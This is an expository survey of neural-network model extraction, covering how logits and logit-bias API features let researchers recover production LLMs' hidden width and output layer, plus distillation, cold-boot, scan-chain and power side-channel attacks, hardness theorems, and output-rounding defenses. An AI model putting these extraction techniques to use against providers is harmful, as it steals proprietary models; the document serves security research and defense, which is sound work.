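A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Its earlier layers turn the prompt into the *hidden state*, a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W with one row per token, which gives one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

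The attacker can infer the width from this difference in size. For example, suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its output layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0), but the attacker sees only the logits.

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
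| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third column equals twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also add a column that is a combination of the first two, because every hidden state is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table therefore has *rank* 2, meaning it has two independent columns, and the attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

The first two columns also reveal the output layer W up to a linear transformation, because they equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden states. The attacker cannot separate the two factors, because for any invertible matrix G, a model with the output layer WG and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of G gives the same logits. This does not prevent the attacker from training a copy, since the copy's earlier layers can learn hidden states that suit WG.

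Rounding makes the count harder because it slightly alters columns that should be exact combinations of others. The attacker uses *singular value decomposition*, which splits the table into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six open models, and the estimated width was within 1 of the true value for five. The estimate for the smallest, GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768, because the model's hidden states use only 757 directions.

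Commercial services did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a *logit bias* of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push four hidden tokens into the top five alongside the token that normally ranks first, which serves as a reference. If a bias of 10 puts a token's log-probability 5 above the reference token's, its true logit is 5 below the reference token's. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gives the full list. This takes 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

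With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of two production models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12. They found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that recovering its output layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. Their measurements for gpt-3.5-turbo showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed a width of 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers would inflate the count.

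OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to Finlayson and colleagues, removing the logit bias would stop the attack, because no known method recovers the full list without it. Hiding the log-probabilities only slows the attack, since the attacker can still raise a token's bias until that token becomes the top choice. The best attack without log-probabilities needs about 15 times as many queries per logit, and OpenAI appeared to be relying on the extra cost.

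### Distilling the layers behind it

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to compute any further layers. Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues train them instead in *Clone What You Can't Steal* (2025). They keep the recovered layer fixed, as in the hybrid attacks on image classifiers, and distill the rest from the victim's logits. They tested this on distilGPT-2, an open model with 81 million parameters. Its six transformer blocks have about 7 million each, so the layers they held fixed contain nearly half of the total.

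The table compares the copies with the victim on WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia text that supplied the training prompts. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always chose among 100 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 100.

| Model | Blocks | Perplexity | Increase over victim | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 6 | 1,826 | – | 1 |
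| Copy | 4 | 2,013 | 10.3% | 0.973 |
| Copy | 6 | 1,959 | 7.3% | 0.977 |
| Copy | 8 | 1,940 | 6.3% | 0.976 |

Gharami and colleagues give only weak evidence that the six-block copy is a high-fidelity clone. The victim model had a perplexity of 1,826, whereas a working model of this kind normally scores well below 100 on such text, so the victim was barely predicting the text at all. Two models can score similarly badly without making the same predictions. The paper also reports a divergence of 15.66 between the two models' token probabilities, where 0 would mean a perfect match. If that is an average per token in natural logarithms, the copy typically gave the victim's likely tokens probabilities millions of times lower than the victim did.

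The similarity of the hidden states is also hard to interpret. A copy built on WG should have hidden states that differ from the victim's by the unknown transformation, so comparing them directly is meaningful only after undoing that transformation. The similarity score also barely changes with the number of blocks.

It would have been more informative to measure how often the copy picks the same next token as the victim, and to compare the copy with one distilled in the same way but without the recovered layer. Without that baseline, the results don't establish whether recovering the layer improved the copy. The attack also assumes that the oracle returns more logits per answer than the hidden width, which for this victim means at least 769, while OpenAI's interface showed five.

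### Weights read from a chilled memory chip

An attacker who holds the device can sometimes read the weights directly, though with errors. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) attacked a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, connected to an Intel neural network accelerator. The model file can be encrypted in storage, but the computer has to decrypt it in memory before use. Very cold memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power. The researchers cooled the chip to −30 °C with a can of compressed air, restarted the computer from their own memory card and copied what remained. The equipment cost less than $10.

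They recovered the architecture every time and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. Without any training, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier had 97.66% fidelity on adversarial examples. They did not report fidelity on ordinary pictures, but the copies' accuracy was at most 0.5% lower than the victims', in relative terms.

Training becomes necessary when the memory is warmer or the attack goes less well. The researchers simulated a case in which 1% of the ones in memory turn into zeros and 0.1% of the zeros turn into ones. If half the bits are ones, about 16% of 32-bit weights contain at least one wrong bit, and accuracy fell by as much as 70%. Some errors are easy to spot, because a single wrong bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. The attacker sets implausibly large or small weights to zero. But most bits in a weight affect only its later digits, and a weight with an error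 there still looks ordinary.

The attacker therefore doesn't know which weights are correct and can't freeze them the way Jagielski and colleagues did. Won and colleagues instead start from the damaged weights and train all of them on the victim's probabilities. At each step they leave a random selection of weights unchanged, which keeps the copy from fitting a small set of pictures too closely. With 10,000 unlabeled pictures from a different collection, this reduced the loss of accuracy to between 3% and 8% for six CIFAR-10 classifiers.

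The damaged weights were a useful starting point. For three of the networks, training from scratch on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures left accuracy 34 to 36% below the victim's, compared with 4 to 7% for the repaired copies. Part of that gap may come from the training targets, because the repaired copies learned from the victim's probabilities. But training restored accuracy better than fidelity. Agreement on adversarial examples was 82% or 89%, depending on the size of the alterations, and in some layers the weights ended up further from the victim's than all zeros would have been.

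### Leaked activations and a least-squares fit

Chips often contain a *scan chain*, a test circuit that lets engineers read the internal registers. *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Potluri and Ho, presented in 2023) considers an attacker at a testing facility who uses the scan chain to read the output of every hidden layer. The weights stay hidden, but the attacker knows each layer's inputs and outputs, so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and bias of a sigmoid neuron, as in the attack on logistic regression. The same set of queries supplies equations for all neurons in all layers. The attacker can solve them by least squares, without using gradient descent or looking for critical points or signs.

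The researchers simulated the attack on 14 digit classifiers with up to five layers of weights. It took 785 to 2,049 queries, compared with 50,000 to 3.3 million for an earlier scan-chain attack. The copy's accuracy matched the victim's exactly in 12 cases and was up to one percentage point lower in the other two. The paper doesn't report fidelity.

Some copies are not functionally equivalent to the victim, because many sigmoid neurons in deeper layers output values very close to 0 or 1, and rounding then makes some equations redundant. In one network, each third-layer neuron had 65 unknowns but only 46 independent equations. Jiang and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest weights, which works well on test digits but may not match the victim on other inputs. The method also relies on sigmoid being reversible, since a ReLU neuron would give no equation for inputs that turn it off.

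### Why power analysis is harder than it looked

The power a chip draws depends partly on how many bits change in its registers. In *correlation power analysis*, the attacker records the power use for many inputs and predicts how many bits would change for each candidate value of a weight. The attacker keeps the value whose predictions best fit the recordings, then moves on to the next weight. The method is a standard way to steal encryption keys, and earlier studies used it to recover some weights, mostly from the first layers of small or untrained networks.

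In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on whole trained networks. They simulated recordings without noise, a better signal than a real attacker would have. Under these conditions, fewer than ten recordings reveal an AES cipher key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight exactly in a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

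One reason is rounding. A network computes a weighted sum by adding one product at a time, and 16-bit numbers just above 8 are about 0.008 apart. If the sum so far is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.002 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot distinguish a weight that gives 0.001 from one that gives 0.002. The other reason is that deeper layers respond more similarly to different pictures, which leaves fewer differences to measure.

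An approximate copy is much easier to obtain. With 5,000 recordings, the copy of the eight-layer network matched the victim's accuracy, and adversarial examples built with the copy worked about as well as those built with the victim's weights. An 11-layer network took 20,000 recordings. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 recordings were not enough, and the computation alone cost more than $5,000.

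In such cases the attacker can keep the layers recovered so far and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues trained the remaining layers on labeled CIFAR-10 pictures instead of the victim's answers. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the victim's accuracy. Among copies that reached this accuracy, those with more recovered layers also produced adversarial examples that fooled the victim more often. The recovered weights therefore made the copy more similar to the victim, not just more accurate. Biswas and colleagues could not establish this from their experiments. Qaiss and colleagues didn't measure label agreement, however, and their recovered layers came from noise-free simulations.

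Realistic noise makes the weights harder to recover. The researchers estimated the noise level from BarraCUDA, an earlier physical attack on graphics processors, and applied it to EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier. Even with 12 million recordings, they recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer exactly, and 1.7% in the second. In a simulation of BarraCUDA's own set-up, the figures were 86% and 76%, but that network had random weights, and the attack used the true values of all earlier weights when recovering each new one.

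Other side-channel attacks from 2026 also rely on additional help or have a narrower task. Kraken, an attack by Qaiss and colleagues, recovers weights from graphics processors but assumes the attacker already knows the preceding weights. Coqueret and colleagues use electromagnetic signals only to learn whether a particular ReLU neuron is on, then compute the weights from queries. Their method extends direct recovery to networks that are not fully connected.

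## Which networks cannot be extracted efficiently, whatever the method?

No attack that relies on queries can efficiently extract every ReLU network. One small network returns zero almost everywhere, and finding the inputs where it doesn't can take more queries than anyone could make. Other networks, with six hidden layers, imitate a cipher so closely that no attack can efficiently produce even a rough copy if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Both kinds are artificial, and no theorem discussed here shows that ordinary trained networks are hard to extract. Efficient algorithms exist for many networks with one or two hidden layers. For deep trained networks that return only labels, researchers disagree about whether the effort required grows exponentially with depth.

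### A network that is zero outside one box

Jagielski and colleagues build their hard network from the kind of three-neuron bump that a search for critical points can miss. For a single input x, this block computes

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2 ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

T is zero outside the interval from a to b and peaks at (b − a)/2 in the middle. The network applies one block to each of k inputs, rescales each peak to 1 and feeds the sum into one more neuron:

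f(x) = ReLU(Σᵢ 2Tᵢ(xᵢ)/(bᵢ − aᵢ) − (k − 1))

If any of the k inputs lies outside its interval, its term is zero, so the sum is at most k − 1 and the network returns 0. At the center of the box, every term is 1, so the network returns 1. The first hidden layer has 3k neurons and the second has one.

The paper divides by bᵢ − aᵢ without the factor of 2, which must be a slip, but the theorem still holds with the corrected formula. Without the factor, each term would peak at ½, so the sum could never exceed k − 1 when k ≥ 2, and the function would be zero everywhere. For example, with k = 2 and both intervals running from 0.25 to 0.5, T is 0.125 at the center. The printed formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 there, and the corrected one gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

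Suppose each input can take p values, as a pixel with 256 brightness levels does. The owner splits the range into p intervals, each centered on one value, and picks one interval for each of the k inputs. These intervals form a box, one of pᵏ possible boxes that don't overlap. If an attacker knows the construction but not the chosen box, each query that returns zero rules out only one box. The search takes about pᵏ queries in the worst case, and about half that on average if the box is placed at random.

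With three pixels there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, boxes to try, far fewer than the 106 billion queries of the largest label-only extraction so far. With ten pixels there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take 38 billion years, although the network has only 31 hidden neurons.

Gradients would not help, because the slope is also zero outside the box. The second-layer neuron is off almost everywhere, which hides all the neurons before it, so a search along random lines finds no critical points. Only an attacker with another source of information, such as the power measurements described earlier, avoids the search.

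However, the bound applies only to functional equivalence. A copy that always returns 0 agrees with this victim on all but one of the pᵏ combinations.

### Checking whether two networks are equivalent

It can be hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function, even when both sets of weights are known. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for inputs made of zeros and ones, so an efficient method that always worked would also solve many other problems for which no efficient algorithm is known.

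Their proof starts from the *subset-sum* problem: given whole numbers v₁, …, v_d and a target T, does some subset add up to T? One network always returns 0. The other has three hidden neurons:

g(x) = ReLU(v·x − T + ½) + ReLU(v·x − T − ½) − 2 ReLU(v·x − T)

The input x has a 1 for every number in the subset, so v·x is the subset's sum. The same block as before is nonzero only if this sum lies within ½ of the target, which for whole numbers means the sum equals the target.

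For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 12, the input (1, 0, 1) gives g = 0.5, so the two networks differ. With a target of 13, none of the eight subsets adds up to 13, so the networks agree on all eight inputs. A program that could always decide whether two networks are equivalent would therefore solve every subset-sum problem.

The theorem rules out only a fast test that can tell, for every pair of networks, whether they are equivalent. An attacker does not need such a test, because an attack can produce an equivalent copy without checking that it is equivalent.

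It also limits what an attack can guarantee. Suppose an efficient attack submitted only zeros and ones and always produced an equivalent copy, and we ran it on g. If every answer were zero, the attack would have to return a copy of the zero network, which would prove that no subset works. If any answer were nonzero, that query would itself be a solution. Either way, the attack would solve subset sum. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an efficient attack of this kind has to make assumptions about the victim.

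This proof requires the inputs to be restricted to zeros and ones. If they can be any real numbers, the input (13/3, 0, 0) distinguishes g from the zero network in the second example.

### Why training fails on deep random networks

Training faces a different obstacle, which *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) analyzes using *statistical queries*. In this setting, the learner picks a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over all inputs, with an error of up to r, but never sees individual answers. Gradient descent works roughly like this, since each step follows an average over many examples. Estimating an average to within r takes about 1/r² examples, so a learner that needs very precise averages needs a lot of data.

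The theorem concerns networks with random weights, inputs of +1 and −1, and a *sign* activation, which outputs +1 for positive sums and −1 for negative ones. Beating guessing by a fixed margin requires either the number of statistical queries or their precision to grow exponentially with the number of layers. Das and colleagues also show that a linear function beats guessing by an exponentially small margin, so the bound is close to the best possible.

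The reason is that random layers pull similar inputs apart. If the cosine of the angle between two inputs is c, the expected cosine after one wide layer is

(2/π) arcsin c

If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34 over the first three layers. After ten layers it is about 0.015, so the labels of two nearly identical inputs are almost unrelated. Averages over many inputs are nearly the same for most choices of weights, so they provide almost no information about the weights.

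Jagielski and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason most learning-based attacks struggle with fidelity. But the proof does not cover ReLU, for which Das and colleagues could only conjecture the key step. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the bound to other activations that meet a technical condition.

Experiments suggest that ReLU networks behave similarly. Das and colleagues generated 10 million labeled examples from each of several random networks with 2 to 20 layers of 50 neurons, then trained copies with the same architecture. They measured the chance that a copy ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. With sign, ReLU and sigmoid activations, the score was close to 1 for shallow networks and fell to 0.5 for deep ones. With sigmoid it was still 0.95 at 11 layers, then dropped abruptly. Making the copies twice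 as wide did not help.

There is also a hardness proof for ReLU networks, but it uses specially constructed weights instead of random ones. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs.

### What solving equations adds

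These bounds don't apply to direct recovery, which chooses each input and uses the exact answer. For example, suppose a network computes *parity*, reading 100 bits and returning 1 if an odd number of certain secret bits are 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this. Half of all inputs return 1 whichever bits are secret, so averages reveal almost nothing about which bits those are. With averages accurate to 0.001, a statistical-query learner needs on the order of 10²⁴ queries, while an attacker who chooses inputs needs 100, because setting one bit to 1 at a time and the rest to 0 shows whether that bit counts. Even random examples are enough for an attacker who solves the resulting linear equations instead of training.

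Similarly, the location of a critical point, where one neuron switches, barely affects an average over the whole input distribution, but an attacker can query inputs just to either side of that point.

A hybrid attack may lose this advantage when it switches to training. If the attacker has recovered four layers of a ten-layer random network, gradient descent still has to learn a six-layer random network from the values the recovered layers compute. Each recovered layer should reduce the computation needed by a constant factor, but the remaining computation would still grow exponentially with the number of layers left.

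This comparison is approximate, since ordinary training uses individual answers and real victim networks do not have random weights. It also matters little for the hybrids tested so far. The 2020 attack trained only biases and an output layer, and the 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10 left at most two whole hidden layers to training, so a bound that grows with depth cannot explain their low agreement.

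### Networks that resist chosen queries

Some networks cannot be extracted efficiently even by an attacker who chooses every input and sees exact outputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues construct such networks from *pseudorandom functions*, cryptographic functions that turn a secret key and a string of bits into a bit that looks random. Without the key, no efficient program can predict the bit for a new string noticeably better than by guessing, even after choosing many other strings and seeing their bits.

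A ReLU network can compute such a function, with the key built into its weights. But an attacker can also submit fractions and negative numbers, which might expose the network's internal workings. The construction closes this route by wrapping the pseudorandom function f_s in extra layers:

F(z) = ReLU(f_s(N₁(z)) − N₂(z))

N₁ converts each input to a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. A ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1, so N₁ has a narrow ramp near zero. N₂ is large on that ramp, which forces the output to zero there. The attacker could therefore work out the answer to any query z from the answer to the corresponding string of bits, so submitting real numbers reveals nothing more than submitting bits.

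An efficient extraction attack on F would thus predict the pseudorandom function and break the assumption behind it. One version relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which concerns a problem used in key exchange, and needs four hidden layers for the pseudorandom function and two for the wrapping. Another relies on *learning with errors*, a problem about noisy linear equations, and needs a different fixed number of layers.

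The result also covers approximate copies. No efficient attack can bring the mean squared error on Gaussian inputs down to 1/16, whereas always answering ½ gives an error of at most 1/4. The proof allows any efficient use of queries, so it applies to training, direct recovery and hybrids. It describes how the work required grows with the size of the network, but does not give a number of queries for a particular network.

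### Where efficient extraction is provably possible

Choosing the inputs makes networks with one hidden layer easier to extract. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, these networks are hard to learn from random Gaussian inputs with slightly noisy answers. With chosen inputs and exact answers, the algorithm of Chen, Klivans and Meka learns all of them in polynomial time.

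*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers functionally equivalent copies of many networks with two hidden layers (the third layer in the title is the output). The algorithm first collects the flat boundaries where the network's slope changes. It then follows each boundary past all the others and assigns those that never bend to the first layer.

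The algorithm then finds the first layer's signs by changing one neuron's sum at a time. After recovering the first layer, it can compute an input that makes that layer output any desired list of nonnegative values. The attacker can therefore control the second layer's inputs directly, so extracting the rest of the network becomes a one-hidden-layer problem. The algorithm avoids searching for the second layer's signs by adding a linear function to the copy, as Expand-and-Cluster does.

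The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The oracle returns exact outputs for any real inputs.
- The first layer has no more neurons than there are inputs.
- Changing any first-layer output always changes the final output.
- The weights are in *general position*, which excludes coincidences such as two neurons with the same boundary.

Only a tiny fraction of possible weight settings violate the last condition. Adding a random number between −2⁻ᵈ and 2⁻ᵈ to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always repairs a violation. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, however, that change is around 10⁻²³⁶, far too small to alter a typical 64-bit weight. Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical for reasons like this. They expect trained weights to satisfy the condition because training starts from random values, but warn that pruning, which removes weights after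 training, may cause violations.

The third condition is more restrictive. Daniely and Granot show that it holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. For a first layer of 128 neurons, their result applies only if the second layer has at least 448. The layers of the classifiers attacked so far mostly stay the same width or get narrower. Such networks might still meet the condition, but this result does not guarantee it. The box network fails the condition almost everywhere because its second-layer neuron is nearly always off.

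The table shows what these theorems establish for each depth. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm works for every network of that depth.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Slightly noisy | Hard, under cryptographic assumptions |
| 1 | Chosen | Exact | Efficient for every network, with an approximate copy |
| 2 | Random | Exact | Hard, under cryptographic assumptions |
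| 2 | Chosen | Exact | Efficient under the four conditions above, with an exact copy |
| 6 | Chosen | Exact | Hard, under the Diffie–Hellman assumption |

According to Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, closing the gap between shallow networks and six layers depends largely on the old open question of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function.

### Is label-only extraction polynomial in depth?

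Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented their label-only attack as polynomial in the number of neurons and the depth. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) object in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this claim assumes the attacker can efficiently find dual points for every neuron. A neuron that hardly ever switches has almost no dual points to find.

They trained five networks on handwritten digits and five on pictures of clothing, each with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, and recorded how often each neuron was on for Gaussian noise. In each layer they picked out the neurons that were on least often and those that were off least often. Both of these frequencies fell exponentially with depth. In a search for a million dual points, the number found for each neuron was roughly proportional to 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the neuron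 is on. A neuron that is off for one input in a million would therefore yield about 1/250,000 as many dual points as one that is on half the time.

A dead neuron does no harm to the copy, because it contributes nothing. A *persistent* neuron, which is always on, does contribute. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are outputs of one layer, and the next layer contains

c = ReLU(u₁ + 2u₂ + 5)

Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative, c never switches off, and no number of queries can reveal its boundary. Now take a neuron in the following layer that also reads two ordinary neurons, a and b:

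s = ReLU(2a − b + 3c − 1)

An attacker who leaves out c has to explain the boundary of s with a and b alone. The result is inexact because c also varies along that boundary. Ito and colleagues derived a bound on the error and tested it by leaving out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer. As they added dual points, the errors in the tenth layer's signatures shrank and then leveled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot change the width of the victim's network.

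Their remedy, *cross-layer extraction*, uses the fact that a persistent neuron never needs its ReLU. Substituting the formula for c gives

s = ReLU(2a − b + 3u₁ + 6u₂ + 14)

The boundary of s is flat in terms of a, b, u₁ and u₂, so the attacker can recover the signature (2, −1, 3, 6). The last two entries give the ratio of c's weights, 1 to 2. The attacker removes the ReLU from c and doesn't need c's sign or original bias. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the neurons' joint effect. In a test on a layer with 13 persistent neurons out of 256, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly.

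The copy is correct as long as those neurons keep behaving the same way. If 20 neurons are persistent or dead and each changes state on at most one input in a million, the copy matches on at least 99.998% of inputs, assuming the rest of the recovery is exact. This suggests that the exponential effort is needed mainly for functional equivalence. An attacker who accepts a small error rate can ignore the rarest state changes, and the number of queries needed to find the others grows only in inverse proportion to that rate.

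The evidence for exponential growth has limits. Ito and colleagues measured the trend in one type of network but did not prove it, and their probabilities apply to inputs of Gaussian noise. An attacker can use inputs from another distribution, on which some neurons may switch more often. Earlier researchers had noticed persistent neurons but thought them unimportant. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues called them rare, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their network.

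The label-only demonstration that Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later added does not resolve the objection, because each neuron in its artificial network is on for about half of the inputs, which is the condition in dispute. The 2026 extractions by Ito and colleagues do not resolve it either. The number of dual points increased 20-fold from four to six hidden layers, which fits both exponential growth by a factor of 4.5 per layer and polynomial growth with roughly the seventh power of the depth.

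Ito and colleagues expect persistent neurons to cause the same trouble when the oracle returns logits, because their boundaries are just as inaccessible.

### From worst cases to trained networks

The networks in the hardness proofs have either random weights or weights designed to make learning difficult. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against applying such results to practice. According to the paper, a related theorem shows that networks can encode cryptographic problems when the data may follow any distribution, but it does not show that practical networks are unlearnable.

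Trained networks, unlike random ones, were found by gradient descent. Another training run on similar data usually produces a network of similar accuracy, so most of the victim's correct answers must be learnable. This reasoning does not extend to the victim's mistakes or its answers on noise, and trained copies tend to disagree with their victims on both.

A trained network can also contain a part that is hard to extract. Its owner could use 31 extra neurons to add the ten-pixel box function to one of the logits, and an attacker would have almost no chance of obtaining a functionally equivalent copy. But a copy without the box would be just as useful to the attacker, since it would still match the victim on all but about one in 10²⁴ combinations of those ten pixels. It is much harder to make a network's everyday predictions difficult to copy, and none of these theorems shows how to do that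 for a useful classifier.

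## Which features of a deployed model stop the attacks in practice?

The features that still stop direct recovery of the weights mostly belong to the service rather than the network: coarse or label-only answers, inputs restricted to real pictures or words, and limits on the number of queries. Secret architectures and unusual activation functions also used to stop it, but attacks published since 2025 have overcome many such cases. Most of these features do little against an attacker who only wants to train a copy.

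*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual assumptions of direct recovery, which are that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any list of real numbers, and that the victim computes with 64-bit numbers. Earlier attacks also assumed ReLU activations. Most need raw scores, and all need neurons that differ enough to tell apart. When one of these conditions doesn't hold, a particular stage of the attack fails, such as the search for critical points or the test for signs.

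### A second difference lost to rounding

Direct recovery depends on the last digits of nearly equal outputs. The small network used earlier shows what happens when those digits are missing:

O(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

At the critical point (1, 1, 0), the output is −5.5 and the first neuron's true signature is (1, −0.5, 0). Near −5.5, neighboring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0039 apart. The table shows the outputs after a forward and a backward step of 0.001, first exactly and then rounded to 16 bits.

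| Direction | Exact outputs | 16-bit outputs | Exact second difference | 16-bit second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | −5.496, −5.498 | −5.4961, −5.4961 | 0.006 | 0.0078 |
| e₂ | −5.502, −5.495 | −5.5039, −5.4961 | 0.003 | 0 |
| e₃ | −5.502, −5.498 | −5.5039, −5.4961 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker recovers the signature as (1, 0, 0), losing the second weight, and the bias as −1 instead of −0.5. The errors would be larger in a real 16-bit network, which also rounds its inputs and every intermediate result.

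A longer step reduces the effect of rounding. With a step of 0.1, the rounded second differences are 0.598 and 0.301, which gives a ratio of 0.503 instead of 0.5. But a longer step is also more likely to cross another neuron's boundary.

Abad and colleagues measured the effect on digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. The second column below gives the share of attempted single-neuron crossings that they could use. The errors are medians of each neuron's largest weight or bias error, after scaling its weight vector to length 1.

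| Arithmetic | Usable crossings | Error using one output | Error combining all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In a length-1 vector of 784 weights, a typical weight is about 0.036, so an error of 0.22 is several times the size of a typical weight. Combining the outputs helps at 32 bits but not at 16.

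Longer steps were unreliable at low precision because the attacker could no longer tell when a step had crossed a boundary. None of the 14,400 intervals that the program accepted at 64 bits crossed a boundary, but 44% of the accepted intervals in the trained networks did at 32 bits.

Rounding errors can be as large as the output differences the attacker wants to measure, and taking slopes and solving equations can then amplify them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites a 2026 error analysis by Xu and colleagues that documents this problem. Precise arithmetic on the attacker's computer does not help, because it cannot restore digits that the victim model never returned.

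### Rounding the answers on purpose

A provider can keep a precise model and round only its outputs. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a spring 2026 student project at MIT by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested this against the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues. That attack takes steps of around 0.00001, and rounding to the nearest 0.0000000005 was already enough to stop it. Users would not notice, since the average output changed by only one part in ten billion.

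They then designed an attack that expects the rounding. If the attacker moves along a line, the rounded output climbs or falls like a staircase with steps of height s. The attacker counts how many steps lie between two points at a distance R on either side of an input x:

slope ≈ s × (number of steps) / 2R

Rounding shifts the output at each end of the window by at most s/2, so the error in the slope is at most s/2R. The attacker widens the window until the output changes by about 64 steps across it, which limits the relative error to about 1.5%, and narrows it if the output at the middle doesn't lie on a straight line between the ends. In the small network, the slope along x₁ is 4 where both neurons are on, so with steps of 0.0039 the window must be 0.0625 wide for the output to change by 64 steps.

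The differences between the slopes on either side of a boundary then give the signatures, as in the earlier attacks. The table shows how often each attack produced a useful copy. The original attack ran on three small architectures and the adaptive attack on two, with three networks per architecture.

| Outputs rounded to the nearest | Average relative change in output | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
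|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000000005 | 0.00000001% | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.000008 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0005% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.008 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

A copy counted as "useful" if its average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is far from functional equivalence. With the finest rounding, the best copies had errors of around 0.01%, but a copy of a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons was off by 12%.

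Noman and colleagues conclude that a provider is safe if it rounds outputs to the nearest 0.00003 or more coarsely. Their own preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons casts doubt on this. The adaptive attack produced a copy with an 11% error even when outputs were rounded to the nearest 0.008, and failed only at the next level they tried, 0.125. The safe level probably depends on how far apart a network's neuron boundaries are, so a provider can't determine it from experiments on a different network.

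Rounding the weights, a common way to make models smaller and faster, protects much less. In the same project, the original attack still worked almost perfectly on networks with weights rounded to 16 bits and failed only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights still computes a function made of flat pieces, and if its answers are precise, the attacker can measure that function and recover the rounded weights.

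A provider could also add random noise to each answer. If the noise is independent each time, the attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Ten thousand repetitions reduce the noise by a factor of 100, so with this defense an attack needs more queries but is still possible.

### Neurons that never switch

An attacker cannot find the boundary of a neuron that is always off or always on. This mainly affects deeper layers, since an attacker who can submit any numbers can push every first-layer neuron across its boundary. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed that the attacker can still recover the joint effect of the always-on neurons.

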